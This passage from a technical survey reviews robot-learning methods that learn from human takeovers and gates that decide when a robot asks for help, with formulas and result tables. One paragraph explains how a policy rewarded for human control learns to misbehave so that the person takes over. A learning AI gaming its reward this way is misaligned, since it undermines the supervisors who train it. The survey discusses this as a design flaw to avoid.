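A policy that picks the highest value sets off, drives up to the lorry and brakes, although the person only ever demonstrated the braking.

The example also shows a weakness, which is that any action leading to a state where a person once took over gains value. This happens because the update uses the maximum value in the next state, so the +1 in state 3 spreads to earlier states but the −1 does not. If the car could also change lanes in state 2 and pass the lorry without help, that action would score below 0.9 unless it led just as quickly to another labelled state. A neural network makes this effect less clear-cut because it also carries values over between states that look alike.

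Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to use the labels as rewards, with +1 for each step the person drives and −1 for each overridden action. Temporal-difference learning requires the state that followed each action, which is unknown for an action the car never carried out, so the −1 can't be used. With only the +1 left, the machine's best strategy is to misbehave until the person takes over and then keep them in control. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, the policy learned nothing useful, however much the person helped. Rewards also add up, to as much as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 over a long takeover, whereas PVP's labels keep each value close to 1.

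PVP takes its basic approach from Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), which Li, Peng and Zhou published in 2022. HACO already learned stand-in values from takeovers instead of from a reward, but it kept all its data in one memory and sampled from it evenly. As the machine improved, its own steps filled more of the memory, and the corrections were sampled less often. Peng and colleagues describe policies that could no longer pull away from a standstill even though the person had shown them how several times. To prevent this, PVP draws half of each training batch from each of its two memories. HACO's policy also chose its actions partly at random, which made the driving jittery, and people found it tiring to supervise. PVP's policy therefore always takes the same action in the same state.

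The squares in PVP's loss matter too. Multiplied out, the expression for one takeover step is

2[Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)] + Q(s,a_n)² + Q(s,a_h)² + 2.

The bracket pushes the two values apart, as in an existing method called conservative Q-learning, and the squares keep them from growing without limit. In the driving simulator CARLA, success fell from 73% to 27% with conservative Q-learning alone, to 33% without the balanced batches, and to 20% with a partly random policy. Peng and colleagues ran each of these variants only once.

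### PVP with human drivers

Five college students with driving licences supervised the learning cars, after practising until each had completed at least ten successful episodes. They used a keyboard, a gamepad or a steering wheel, and met the methods in random order. The keyboard results in MetaDrive, with test success measured on roads that the policy had not trained on, were:

| Method | Corrections | All training steps | Intervention rate | Crashes in training | Test success |
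|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39.0K | 51K | 76% | 56 | 5% |
| IWR | 35.8K | 45K | 79% | 52 | 47% |
| HACO | 19.2K | 40K | 48% | 130 | 14% |
| PVP without temporal-difference learning | 13.5K | 40.5K | 34% | 70 | 22% |
| PVP | 14.6K | 40K | 37% | 77 | 86% |

PVP needed the fewest corrections of the four complete methods and produced by far the best policy. Without temporal-difference learning, its success rate fell to 22%, so most of the benefit came from spreading the labels. The best conventional reinforcement-learning method reached 82%, but it took a million steps and crashed about 2,760 times during training.

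PVP had more crashes during training than HG-DAgger, at 1.9 per 1,000 steps compared with 1.1, but HG-DAgger's supervisors did most of the driving themselves. The size of PVP's lead is also uncertain, because HG-DAgger nearly matched it (61% against 62%) when Cai and colleagues used a simulated expert in MetaDrive. The change of supervisor could explain this, since human corrections are less consistent than a program's and plain copying may suffer more from that, but the two experiments also differed in length of training.

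In CARLA, after 24,000 steps, PVP succeeded in 73% of tests, IWR in 60%, HG-DAgger in 47% and HACO in 40%. PVP's policy was better, but it did not reduce human steering, since it used 6,600 corrections compared with 5,700 for IWR and 4,800 for HACO. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a car trained with PVP learned its routes in 16 minutes with 1,200 corrections. PVP also solved a grid world where the learner has to open a door to reach its goal, a task ordinary reinforcement learning failed.

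The students rated each method from 1 to 5. PVP scored 4.8 for doing what they intended and 4.8 for performance, while IWR, the next best, scored 4.0 and 3.7. On the stress scale, where higher scores mean a more relaxed supervisor, PVP scored 4.7, IWR 4.5, HG-DAgger 3.2 and HACO 2.3. With only five raters, the difference between 4.7 and 4.5 is weak evidence that PVP is less stressful than IWR, but HACO's low score fits the complaints about jitter.

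### The takeover as a penalty

PVP labels whatever the person does as good, so a policy trained by a clumsy supervisor learns to drive clumsily. RLIF, which Luo, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by learning from the fact that a takeover happened. The step that leads to a takeover earns a reward of −1, and every other step earns 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that causes as few takeovers as possible.

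Such a policy can in principle become better than the person who trained it. Suppose a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole and can approach from the left or the right. The operator always approaches from the left, where the peg jams half the time and the operator has to take over again one step later. The right-hand approach never jams. A robot that copies the operator will go left and need help half the time. Under RLIF with γ = 0.9, going left has a value of 0.9 × 0.5 × (−1) = −0.45 and going right has a value of 0. Once the robot has tried both sides often enough, it goes right. The operator never has to demonstrate this approach, only recognise a jam, which is easier than avoiding one.

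The operator's judgment still limits what the robot learns. If the operator distrusts an unfamiliar path and takes over whenever the robot leaves the left-hand one, the robot learns to stay on the left. A robot that never moves would also earn the best possible score, 0, unless the operator takes over when nothing happens.

RLIF and PVP can assign opposite values to the same step. In the example with the lorry, driving from state 2 to state 3 is worth 0.9 under PVP and −1 under RLIF, assuming that no further takeover follows the braking. The takeover alone doesn't show which value is fairer. RLIF's is fairer if the mistake was driving so close to the lorry, and PVP's is fairer if the mistake was only failing to brake.

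A penalty also carries less information than a correction, since it marks an action as bad without showing a better one. Zhang and colleagues accept that treating takeovers as penalties raises the theoretical limit on performance, but say it requires a great many takeovers or a long training time. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), four people supervised simulated robot arms under six methods, and RLIF failed to learn the tasks within the allowed number of steps.

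### From HIL-SERL to PACT

A robot can also learn from takeovers and a task reward together. HIL-SERL (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) became the usual point of comparison for this approach on real arms. The robot starts with a few demonstrations, practises while an operator steps in, and receives a reward when it completes the task. It trains on both its own steps and the operator's corrections. Unlike HG-DAgger's policy, its policy can keep improving after it matches the operator. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work of this kind achieved near-perfect success in certain settings.

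Its weakness is that it credits mistakes the operator later repairs. Suppose the robot fumbles a grasp, the operator takes over and repairs it, and the task succeeds 50 steps after the fumble. With γ = 0.98, the final reward of 1 is discounted to 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 at the fumble, the same credit a good move would have received there. The policy therefore learns to repeat the mistake.

PACT (Liu et al.) keeps HIL-SERL's training procedure but reduces this unearned credit. Before practice begins, a small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete. After an episode with a takeover, PACT looks for a point shortly before the takeover where estimated progress fell by more than 0.045 within four steps. The suspect stretch runs from that point until estimated progress begins to recover or the operator takes over.

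PACT then compares the learned values of two actions in the state where the takeover began, the operator's and one drawn from the robot's policy. The operator's action should have the higher value. If it doesn't, PACT subtracts the difference from the training targets throughout the suspect stretch, with a weight of e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 at the first step and 1 at the last. For example, if the policy's action has a value of 0.50 and the operator's 0.40, the target falls by 0.005 for the first suspect step and by 0.10 for the last.

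The same pair of actions also trains the policy directly. Liu and colleagues could have used the logistic preference loss, which depends on the logarithms of the two actions' probabilities. But as a policy becomes more certain, its spread σ shrinks, and the slope of that loss can grow in proportion to 1/σ². A tenfold drop in σ can make an update a hundred times as large. PACT avoids this by working with distances:

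loss = |ā − a_h|² + 1 / (|ā − a_n|² + ε).

Here, ā is the policy's average action and ε is a small positive constant. The first term pulls ā towards the operator's action, and the second pushes it away from the rejected one. PACT stores only the pair from the first step of each takeover.

Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. The robot had to press down a toaster handle, insert a block into a shape sorter, pick a toy banana from a plate, put an eggplant on a plate, and move a part from one peg to another. In each pair of figures, HIL-SERL comes first.

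| Task | Success | Intervention rate | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 85% / 95% | 43.6% / 19.1% | 23.2 / 21.4 |
| Insertion | 73% / 90% | 45.3% / 32.5% | 51.8 / 30.3 |
| Pick | 67% / 95% | 35.8% / 26.1% | 75.0 / 46.6 |
| Pick and place | 55% / 70% | 54.9% / 36.6% | 110.8 / 94.5 |
| Assembly | 10% / 62.5% | 56.0% / 47.2% | 142.6 / 122.1 |
| Average | 58% / 82.5% | 47.1% / 32.3% | 80.7 / 63.0 |

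PACT did better on every measure in every task, but the gains varied. On the toaster task, it more than halved the intervention rate but saved less than two minutes. Much of the rise in average success came from the hardest task, where the operator still controlled almost half of the steps.

Both parts of the method contributed. On the insertion task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 60% without the corrected values and 80% without the direct training of the policy. Removing the direct training raised the intervention rate more, from 32.5% to 45%. PACT's values for the suspect stretches ended up below the return that the robot collected afterwards, and in four of the five tasks they were further from it than HIL-SERL's values were. The operator's rescue had raised that return, so the gap isn't necessarily a fault, but it means that the values are deliberately pessimistic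 and no longer estimate the chance of success.

### Deciding how far to trust a correction

PACT draws the policy towards the operator's action in the same way in every state. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, vary the strength of this pull. A small network, the gate, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each state, and the preference loss is multiplied by it. In states where the robot acted alone, training pushes the gate towards 0. In states where a person took over, its target is

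σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action)),

where σ is the logistic function from the preference loss. If the two values are 0.8 and 0.3, the target is σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. Once the policy has found an action that is better by the same amount, the target drops to 0.38. The task reward here is at most 1, so the two values will rarely differ by more than 1, and the target will usually stay between about 0.27 and 0.73. The gate therefore softens an outdated correction without switching it off.

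A test on a bell-pressing task suggests that where the gate opens matters more than how far it opens. When Mo and colleagues replaced the gate with a constant strength of 0.5, the robot succeeded 76% of the time. When they kept the gate but used 0.5 as the target for every takeover state, the robot succeeded 100% of the time, as it did with the full method, but took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Without the task reward, it succeeded only 34% of the time.

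Most of the methods did well on the bell task, but their results differed more when the robot had to push a ball or move a sandbag. OHP-RL succeeded 70% of the time on the ball and 68% on the sandbag, compared with 36% and 16% for HIL-SERL, 32% and 34% for a version of PVP that Mo and colleagues had adapted to these tasks, and 6% and 4% for HACO. SiLRI, which learns how strongly to imitate the person in each state, came closest to OHP-RL, with 46% on the ball and 66% on the sandbag.

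SiLRI and OHP-RL each use a single strength for the whole action, but a correction may be precise in one joint and careless in another. BEE, by Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, makes use of this difference. It starts from a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The model itself stays fixed, and a small second policy learns to adjust its proposals. A separate network learns from past takeovers how a person would change a given proposal, and predicts both the average change and its spread for each dimension of the action. The corrections then become a limit on how far the robot may depart from what a person would probably do:

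(1/D) × sum over dimensions of (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i² ≤ ε.

D is the number of dimensions, a_i is the robot's action in dimension i, â_i is the predicted human action and σ_i is its predicted spread. Within this limit, the second policy seeks the highest reward while staying fairly close to the model's proposal. When Zhao and colleagues measured corrections to a robot plugging in a phone charger, the spread differed about threefold between the arm's joints. The same deviation therefore counts about nine times as much in the most consistent joint as in the most variable one.

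Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with RLT, which trains on corrections without weighing their reliability. On three real tasks, BEE succeeded in 100%, 85% and 90% of trials, and RLT in 58%, 22% and 73%. The intervention rates were 12%, 17% and 65% for BEE and 23%, 62% and 85% for RLT. On a simulated task, BEE had the higher success rate but needed slightly more intervention. RLT also reached 97% on the charger task with about three times as much practice, so BEE's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. BEE treats consistency as a sign of quality, so if an operator always aims a little too far to the left, it will set a tight limit around a poor action.

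Q-OIL uses corrections as hints about what to try. Teegavarapu and colleagues first studied eight people supervising simulated robots and found that their corrections were often worse than their ordinary demonstrations. The trained robots also tended to solve the task differently from how their supervisors had shown. Q-OIL therefore adds a small bonus to the reward for every step the person controls, so the robot explores similar actions but can abandon them if they don't work.

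This looks like the reward of +1 that failed for Peng and colleagues, and with a single set of values it would have the same flaw. Take the lorry example again, with a bonus of 0.5 for the braking and no other reward. Temporal-difference learning would give the step before the takeover a value of 0.45 and the one before that 0.41, so the robot would learn to bring takeovers about. Q-OIL prevents this by learning two sets of values:

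target for the task values = reward + γ × next task value
target for the optimistic values = reward + b + γ × next task value.

The policy follows the optimistic values, but both targets estimate future returns from the task values alone. The 0.5 bonus therefore raises the value of braking but not of the steps that led to it. In simulation, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a version with a single set of values got worse as the bonus grew. PVP can't separate its values this way because it has no task reward, so it would have nothing left to spread to earlier steps.

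In the tests with four people, Q-OIL learned better policies than the other five methods and needed fewer takeovers. On three tasks with a real arm and one operator, its success rate was 10% to 50% higher than that of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. It also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model that controlled two arms. After training, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, and poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of 10. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning but gave no bonus had success rates of 0% and 30% on these two tasks.

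The starting policy may matter as much as the way a method uses corrections. EXPO-FT trains the whole vision-language-action model, together with a small network that adjusts its actions, and simply writes the operator's corrections over the actions they replaced. Dong and colleagues report 30 successes in 30 trials on every task they tested, after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice on the robot. But they began practice only once the model succeeded about 40% of the time, and collected extra demonstrations where it fell short. Those 19 minutes can't be compared directly with PACT's 63 because PACT trains a small policy for each task from 20 demonstrations.

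### Letting a program make most of the corrections

These methods all try to learn more from what the person does, while *Easy-IIL* reduces how much the person has to do. In conventional interactive learning, people record the first demonstrations and then make every correction. Zhang and colleagues give most of this work to an assistant program. The person still has to record one demonstration, divide it into stages, and mark the parts where the robot is close to an object.

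The assistant compares the current camera image with the demonstration to find how far the object has moved and turned, then shifts the recorded path by the same amount. If the arm strays too far, the assistant plans a new path from the arm's current position. In the experiments, it supplied the other nine of the ten initial demonstrations, and the person stepped in only when it was about to fail.

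The learner then practises in four rounds of five attempts. The learner and the assistant take control at random in blocks of eight actions, and the assistant's probability of taking a block falls from 70% in the first round to 49%, 34% and 24% in the next three. DAgger uses essentially the same random switching. A human driver experiences this switching as lag, but it doesn't affect a program that plans afresh from the arm's current position. The learner has no control close to an object, where small errors do more harm. When Zhang and colleagues lifted this restriction, people had to step in considerably more often. Training uses the actions of the assistant and the person, and ignores the learner's own.

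The final policies performed about as well as those of HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius, with average success rates less than four percentage points apart, despite the nine- to tenfold cut in human actions. With a total of 30 demonstrations and practice attempts, the learner succeeded on 90% and 86% of trials in two simulated tasks, compared with 92% and 89% for its assistant. With 80, it reached 98% and 94%. The learner therefore outperformed the assistant only with more data, which takes little human effort to collect with the assistant's help. After fine-tuning on a single demonstration, a pretrained vision-language-action model succeeded on only 22% and 14% of trials, so it could not easily have replaced the assistant.

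The participants in the workload study were between 20 and 27 years old and used the methods in random order. Their reported workload fell by a little over half, and the size of this drop is more persuasive than the p-value, which Zhang and colleagues give as below 0.01. Only five people rated the two tasks on the real arm, and an exact version of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.03 with five pairs of scores, so the p-value for those tasks must rest on pooled or repeated ratings.

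## When should the robot ask for help?

Even when an assistant program makes most of the corrections, somebody still has to watch the robot for problems. Robot-gated methods automate this with a gate, a rule that computes a number at every step and calls the person when the number crosses a threshold. The methods differ mainly in what the number measures.

### Disagreement and doubt

One natural criterion for asking is how far the robot's action is from the expert's. The robot can't know the expert's action without asking, so Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict whether the two would differ. Their method, SafeDAgger, counts a state as unsafe if the squared difference between the two steering angles exceeds 0.0025, which is a difference of more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose this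 threshold so that roughly 20% of the first training examples counted as unsafe. The second network needs the expert's actions during training, but not when it is used to decide who drives. Whenever it predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only those states go into the training set.

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program that knew the positions of all the cars. A policy trained only by behaviour cloning drove its test laps perfectly when the gate could hand control to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly by itself. DAgger improved more slowly with training sets of the same size drawn at random from its driving, which suggests that the gate selected useful states. However, the gate compared only steering, so a car that steered correctly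 but failed to brake would have counted as safe.

A fixed limit on disagreement has another weakness. A small steering error hardly matters on an open road but can be disastrous beside a wall, so any single threshold is too strict in one place or too loose in the other. An untrained policy may also agree with the expert by chance in a dangerous state. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of doubt. They trained several networks on the same data and compared their proposed actions. The networks tend to agree in states that resemble the training data and to diverge elsewhere. If five networks propose steering angles of 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13, the variance is 0.0002. If they propose −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, it is about 0.11. The machine keeps control only if

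|ā − a_h|² ≤ τ and variance ≤ χ,

where ā is the networks' average action, a_h is the expert's action, and τ and χ are the two thresholds.

The first condition uses the expert's actual action, so the expert has to supply an action at every step and can't stop watching. Menda and colleagues wanted to make training safer and explicitly did not address the number of queries. Later researchers, including Cai and colleagues in their comparison with AIM, turned EnsembleDAgger into a robot-gated method by having the robot ask for help based on the variance alone.

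Menda and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated pendulum, setting each to let the machine act in the same number of states. The doubt rule let it act in states close to the recorded ones, while the disagreement rule let it act in a scattered set that included dangerous states where the two actions happened to match. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

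Doubt measures unfamiliarity, so it indicates danger only if the expert normally stays well away from danger. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the task forces the expert close to an unsafe state. A robot putting a glass on a crowded shelf may have seen the situation many times and still be likely to break something. Menda and colleagues also give no method for choosing τ and χ.

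### When to hand control back

SafeDAgger uses predicted disagreement both to begin and to end a takeover, so control switches back and forth between the robot and the person when the prediction hovers around the threshold. LazyDAgger, which Hoque and colleagues built on SafeDAgger, also starts a takeover when the predicted disagreement exceeds a threshold. Once the person is in control, however, the program can measure the disagreement directly, and it ends the takeover only when the measured disagreement falls below a second, lower threshold.

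Suppose the prediction is accurate and the disagreement over seven steps is 0.12, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02. With a single threshold of 0.10, control switches between the robot and the expert six times. With thresholds of 0.10 for calling the expert and 0.025 for returning control to the robot, it switches twice. During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the expert's actions, so that the expert has to demonstrate small recoveries.

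Hoque and colleagues tested the two gates on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. They trained one policy on 20 demonstrations and did not update it during the test, so the results show the effect of help during the task, not of learning from that help. Over ten attempts with each gate, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches of control and SafeDAgger 53, so LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer. The robot completed the task eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger. The person performed 43 actions with LazyDAgger and 34 with SafeDAgger, so LazyDAgger avoided 32 switches but required nine more actions. It was therefore less work for the person if a switch took longer than 9/32 ≈ 0.28 of an action, which is almost certain when an action means choosing where to grasp a cloth and how to pull it.

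The failures show that LazyDAgger improved on SafeDAgger's rule for handing control back to the robot. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failed attempts reached the limit of 15 actions because takeovers ended before the person had got the cloth past the difficult part. None of LazyDAgger's attempts failed this way. In SafeDAgger's other three failures and both of LazyDAgger's, the gate didn't call for help even though the robot's action was far from the expert's. A better rule for handing back control can't prevent these failures, because it applies only after the person has been called.

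### Novelty, risk and a budget

To catch failures in familiar states, *ThriftyDAgger* adds a second test to the variance of an ensemble. A network learns Q(s,a), the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy, slightly discounted for delay. The risk is

risk(s,a) = 1 − Q(s,a).

The robot asks for help if either novelty, measured by the variance, or risk is too high. It takes back control when the person's and robot's actions are close and the risk has fallen below the median for the states the robot has visited. A state must therefore look much safer to end a takeover than to avoid one, as in LazyDAgger.

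The supervisor sets a budget, α, instead of choosing the thresholds for calling by hand. The program then sets each threshold so that a share α of the visited states exceed it. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 visited states, the 100 most novel states exceed the novelty threshold and the 100 riskiest exceed the risk threshold. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to thread a ring over a cylinder, novelty set off calls at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%.

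After training on this task with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, 48 for LazyDAgger and 24 for SafeDAgger. Without either the novelty or the risk test, ThriftyDAgger fell to 49. On a harder block-stacking task, it reached 52, slightly below HG-DAgger's 56. Without the novelty test, it reached only 8. A surgical robot that learned to route a cable around four pegs succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger.

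A 1% budget limits how often the robot calls for help but not how long each takeover lasts, so the person can do much more than 1% of the work. During 10,000 training steps on the ring task, ThriftyDAgger made only 84 calls, but the person steered for 4,153 steps, or 42% of the total. Under HG-DAgger, the person steered for 1,705 steps. ThriftyDAgger had almost two and a half times as many corrections to learn from, so its better policy can't be credited to the timing of its calls alone.

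The three-robot study described earlier gives better evidence that a gate can save human attention. Its ten participants did the ring task for 350 steps with each method, taking the methods in random order. With the robot-gated methods, they played the memory game, matching pairs of cards, until a chime called them to a robot. They did not play it with HG-DAgger, which required them to watch the robots all the time.

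| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 220 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots did 80% more work and people found 58% more pairs than with the next best methods. People also steered less than with any other method, the opposite of the training result. But the task suited robot gating because the simulation waited for a key press whenever a person had control, so a participant who took a few seconds to work out the situation lost time but didn't drop a ring.

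### Showing the plan

These gates discard the robot's planned action when they request help. *ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) instead has the robot show its plan to the person. If the person approves the plan, the robot carries it out and stores it as a demonstration. If the plan is wrong for the current instruction but right for another, the person can relabel it. For example, if a robot told to pick up the red block plans to grasp the blue one, the plan can be used as a demonstration of picking up the blue block. The person has to demonstrate the correct action only when the plan is wrong for the current instruction.

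These verdicts also show how well the robot's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, so the program can adjust the threshold to meet a target. The user can set a target for sensitivity (the share of bad plans the gate catches), specificity (the share of good plans it lets through), or minimum success rate. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are bad. A gate with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity stops 18 bad plans and 24 good ones, so the person has to review 42 plans, and two bad ones get through. Raising the sensitivity catches more bad plans but also stops more good ones.

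The robot also asks about some plans at random, regardless of how uncertain it is. Otherwise, the person would never judge the plans that the robot was sure of, and the program couldn't estimate how many of them were bad. In training, the program prioritizes examples by their age, the robot's uncertainty and whether the robot's plan was valid.

A person can approve a grasp before the arm moves, but cannot approve ten steering angles a second. Luijkx and colleagues therefore intend the method for robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as grasping or inserting, and only need to learn where and how to apply them.

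### Predicting where a person would step in

AIM learns from expert takeovers when to ask for help. Cai and colleagues illustrate the need for this with two drives in MetaDrive. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the expert wanted to take over, but the ensemble's variance stayed low. In the other, a practised policy was handling a curve well, but the variance rose high enough to trigger a request for help. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, or differ over details that don't matter.

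AIM trains a value Q(s,a) to be high when a person would probably override action a in state s. Its loss is

loss = average over takeover steps of [(Q(s,a_h) + 1)² + f · (Q(s,a_n) − 1)²]
  + average over all steps of [Q(s,a) − γ max Q(s′,a′)]².

Here a_h is the person's action and a_n is the machine's. The factor f is 1 if |a_n − a_h|² is greater than a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. The person's action gets the label −1, and an action that differs clearly from it gets +1. The formula resembles PVP's, but the signs are reversed because a high value now means that the machine should ask for help.

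The other change from PVP is that a_n is the action the current policy would take in that state, not the one the person originally overrode. Suppose the person once braked with an acceleration of −0.8 where the policy proposed +0.5, and ε is 0.1. The squared difference is 1.69, so f = 1 and training raises the value of +0.5 towards 1. Later the policy learns to brake at −0.7. The squared difference is now 0.01, so f = 0 and only the label of −1 for the person's action remains. Since −0.7 is close to −0.8, the network will probably give it a low value too. The gate then no longer triggers a request for help in that state, without manual adjustment.

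The last part of the loss carries high values back to earlier steps, so the car can call for help before it makes the mistake. In the earlier lorry example, accelerating in state 3 has a value of 1, so with γ = 0.9, driving on from state 2 gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. However, the update uses the highest value in the next state, which belongs to the worst action available there, even if the policy wouldn't choose it. A car that has already learned to brake behind the lorry may therefore keep calling for help in state 2 for some time.

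AIM compares the value of its proposed action with a threshold β and calls if

Q(s,a_n) > β.

The program computes the value of the current policy's action in each stored state where the car drove itself, then sets the threshold β at the (1 − δ) quantile of those values. The experiments use δ = 0.05, so with 1,000 stored states, the 50 with the highest values lie above β. The person keeps control until the squared difference between the car's action and their own, |a_n − a_h|², is at most ε. The program sets ε to the average of this squared difference over the corrections from the opening drives that the expert watches.

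Cai and colleagues attribute the fall in AIM's intervention rate to values that fall as the policy improves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because β is a quantile and falls with them. In this respect, δ works much like ThriftyDAgger's budget. The intervention rate can still fall because a better policy agrees with the expert sooner, which shortens takeovers, and because the car enters fewer states like the worst ones in its memory.

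After 2,000 attended steps in MetaDrive, AIM reached a success rate of 0.82, close to the simulated expert's 0.84. PVP reached 0.62 and ThriftyDAgger 0.58. Behaviour cloning reached 0.33. The figures are averages for the best policy from each of five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.06. In the grid world with doors, AIM reached 0.63, ThriftyDAgger 0.42 and PVP 0.34, compared with 0.78 for the expert.

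AIM and ThriftyDAgger both used about 2,000 corrections in MetaDrive, so AIM's lead seems to come from where it asked for help. On a straight test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM asked only near the obstacles, while ThriftyDAgger asked along the whole stretch. AIM's policy also learned to match the expert's actions sooner in situations that required sudden braking or a sharp turn.

AIM leads PVP for a different reason. It collected far more corrections in the same number of attended steps, because PVP's expert spent most of the time watching. Cai and colleagues also trained new policies from scratch on each method's corrections. For the same number of corrections, the policies succeeded about equally often, so AIM's requests for help were roughly as well timed as the takeovers of an expert who watched throughout.

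To compare the gates fairly, Cai and colleagues also trained every interactive method's policy by plain imitation. If that includes PVP, its policy did not learn from its value function as it normally would. This may be why PVP only matched HG-DAgger here, after clearly beating it with human drivers.

Both unusual features of the value function improved AIM's success. When Cai and colleagues removed the term that carries values back to earlier steps, success fell from 0.82 to 0.57. When they used the labels as rewards instead of values, it fell to 0.61. Either change brought AIM down to about the level of the older methods.

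These tests had no human participants, and a call for help just before a row of traffic cones would come too late for someone who had been looking elsewhere. In 2016, Zhang and Cho tried a partial remedy by training SafeDAgger's gate to predict disagreement one second ahead. They saw a similar trend, but their expert was also a program. AIM also assumes that the expert is right, so if a supervisor drives badly, the gate will learn to call for help whenever the car drives differently from the supervisor.

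### Watching the task instead of the policy

The gates above depend on a particular policy, so they have to change whenever it does. *Reward-DAgger* (October 2026) instead estimates how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1, using Robometer-4B, a large pretrained model that takes camera images and a written instruction. The gate checks for a sudden loss of progress, such as when an object slips from the gripper, and for a long stretch without progress, such as when the arm keeps missing its grasp.

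It detects both with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which measures how consistently a series of numbers rises or falls over time. The correlation is 1 if the numbers always rise, −1 if they always fall, and near 0 if there is no trend. The robot calls if

(ρ_short < −0.9 and drop ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0.

The short window contains the latest 75 progress estimates and the long window the latest 225. The drop is the difference between the highest estimate in the short window and the latest one. It is needed because ρ doesn't measure how far the estimates fall. If estimated progress falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.40, then ρ_short = −1 and the drop is 0.20, so the robot calls for help. If it falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.58, ρ_short is still −1 but the drop is only 0.02, so the robot doesn't call. When an arm keeps fumbling at the same stage, the estimates rise and fall without a trend, and the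 second test triggers a call once ρ_long falls below 0. Neither test can trigger a call until its window is full.

The researchers measured detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed attempts in which the gate called for help and the share of successful attempts in which it didn't. On each of four simulated tasks, the best settings reached at least 0.96, higher than any of the five competing gates. More accurate settings called later. Settings with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 called, on average, 18% to 22% of the way through the time allowed for an attempt, and settings with 0.95 called at 30% to 45%. The two windows worked better together than separately. The short window alone could not reach 0.95 on three of the four tasks, and the long window alone was usually slower.

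Settings transferred reliably to other tasks when they were tuned on several tasks, but not when they were tuned on only one. The researchers chose one group of settings using four simulated tasks and kept it unchanged from then on. On two other simulated tasks, balanced accuracy with these settings was 1.3 percentage points lower on one and 0.4 points higher on the other than with settings tuned for those tasks.

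They then used the same settings on a real arm and compared the gate with ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger. Diff-DAgger calls for help when a diffusion policy's training loss is high for the action it proposes. The robot had to stack blocks, pick up a marker and put it in a cup, put bread from a toaster into a bowl, and remove a towel and a screwdriver from a basket. A person supplied the corrections. The table gives the results before training and after one and two rounds, with 20 attempts for each policy. The last column is the return on human effort, which rewards success and penalises calls.

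| Task | Gate | Unaided success | Return on human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | Reward-DAgger | 65 / 75 / 80% | 0.667 / 0.731 / 0.643 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 65 / 70 / 55% | 0.606 / 0.556 / 0.513 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 65 / 75 / 70% | 0.588 / 0.783 / 0.600 |
| Pick | Reward-DAgger | 20 / 30 / 40% | 0.541 / 0.533 / 0.588 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 20 / 25 / 25% | 0.526 / 0.474 / 0.424 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 20 / 35 / 40% | 0.548 / 0.435 / 0.478 |
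| Put | Reward-DAgger | 35 / 40 / 45% | 0.594 / 0.606 / 0.645 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 35 / 35 / 50% | 0.559 / 0.500 / 0.526 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 35 / 20 / 30% | 0.500 / 0.346 / 0.528 |
| Remove | Reward-DAgger | 75 / 85 / 90% | 0.588 / 0.714 / 0.769 |
| | ThriftyDAgger | 75 / 70 / 80% | 0.526 / 0.486 / 0.563 |
| | Diff-DAgger | 75 / 70 / 80% | 0.545 / 0.613 / 0.773 |

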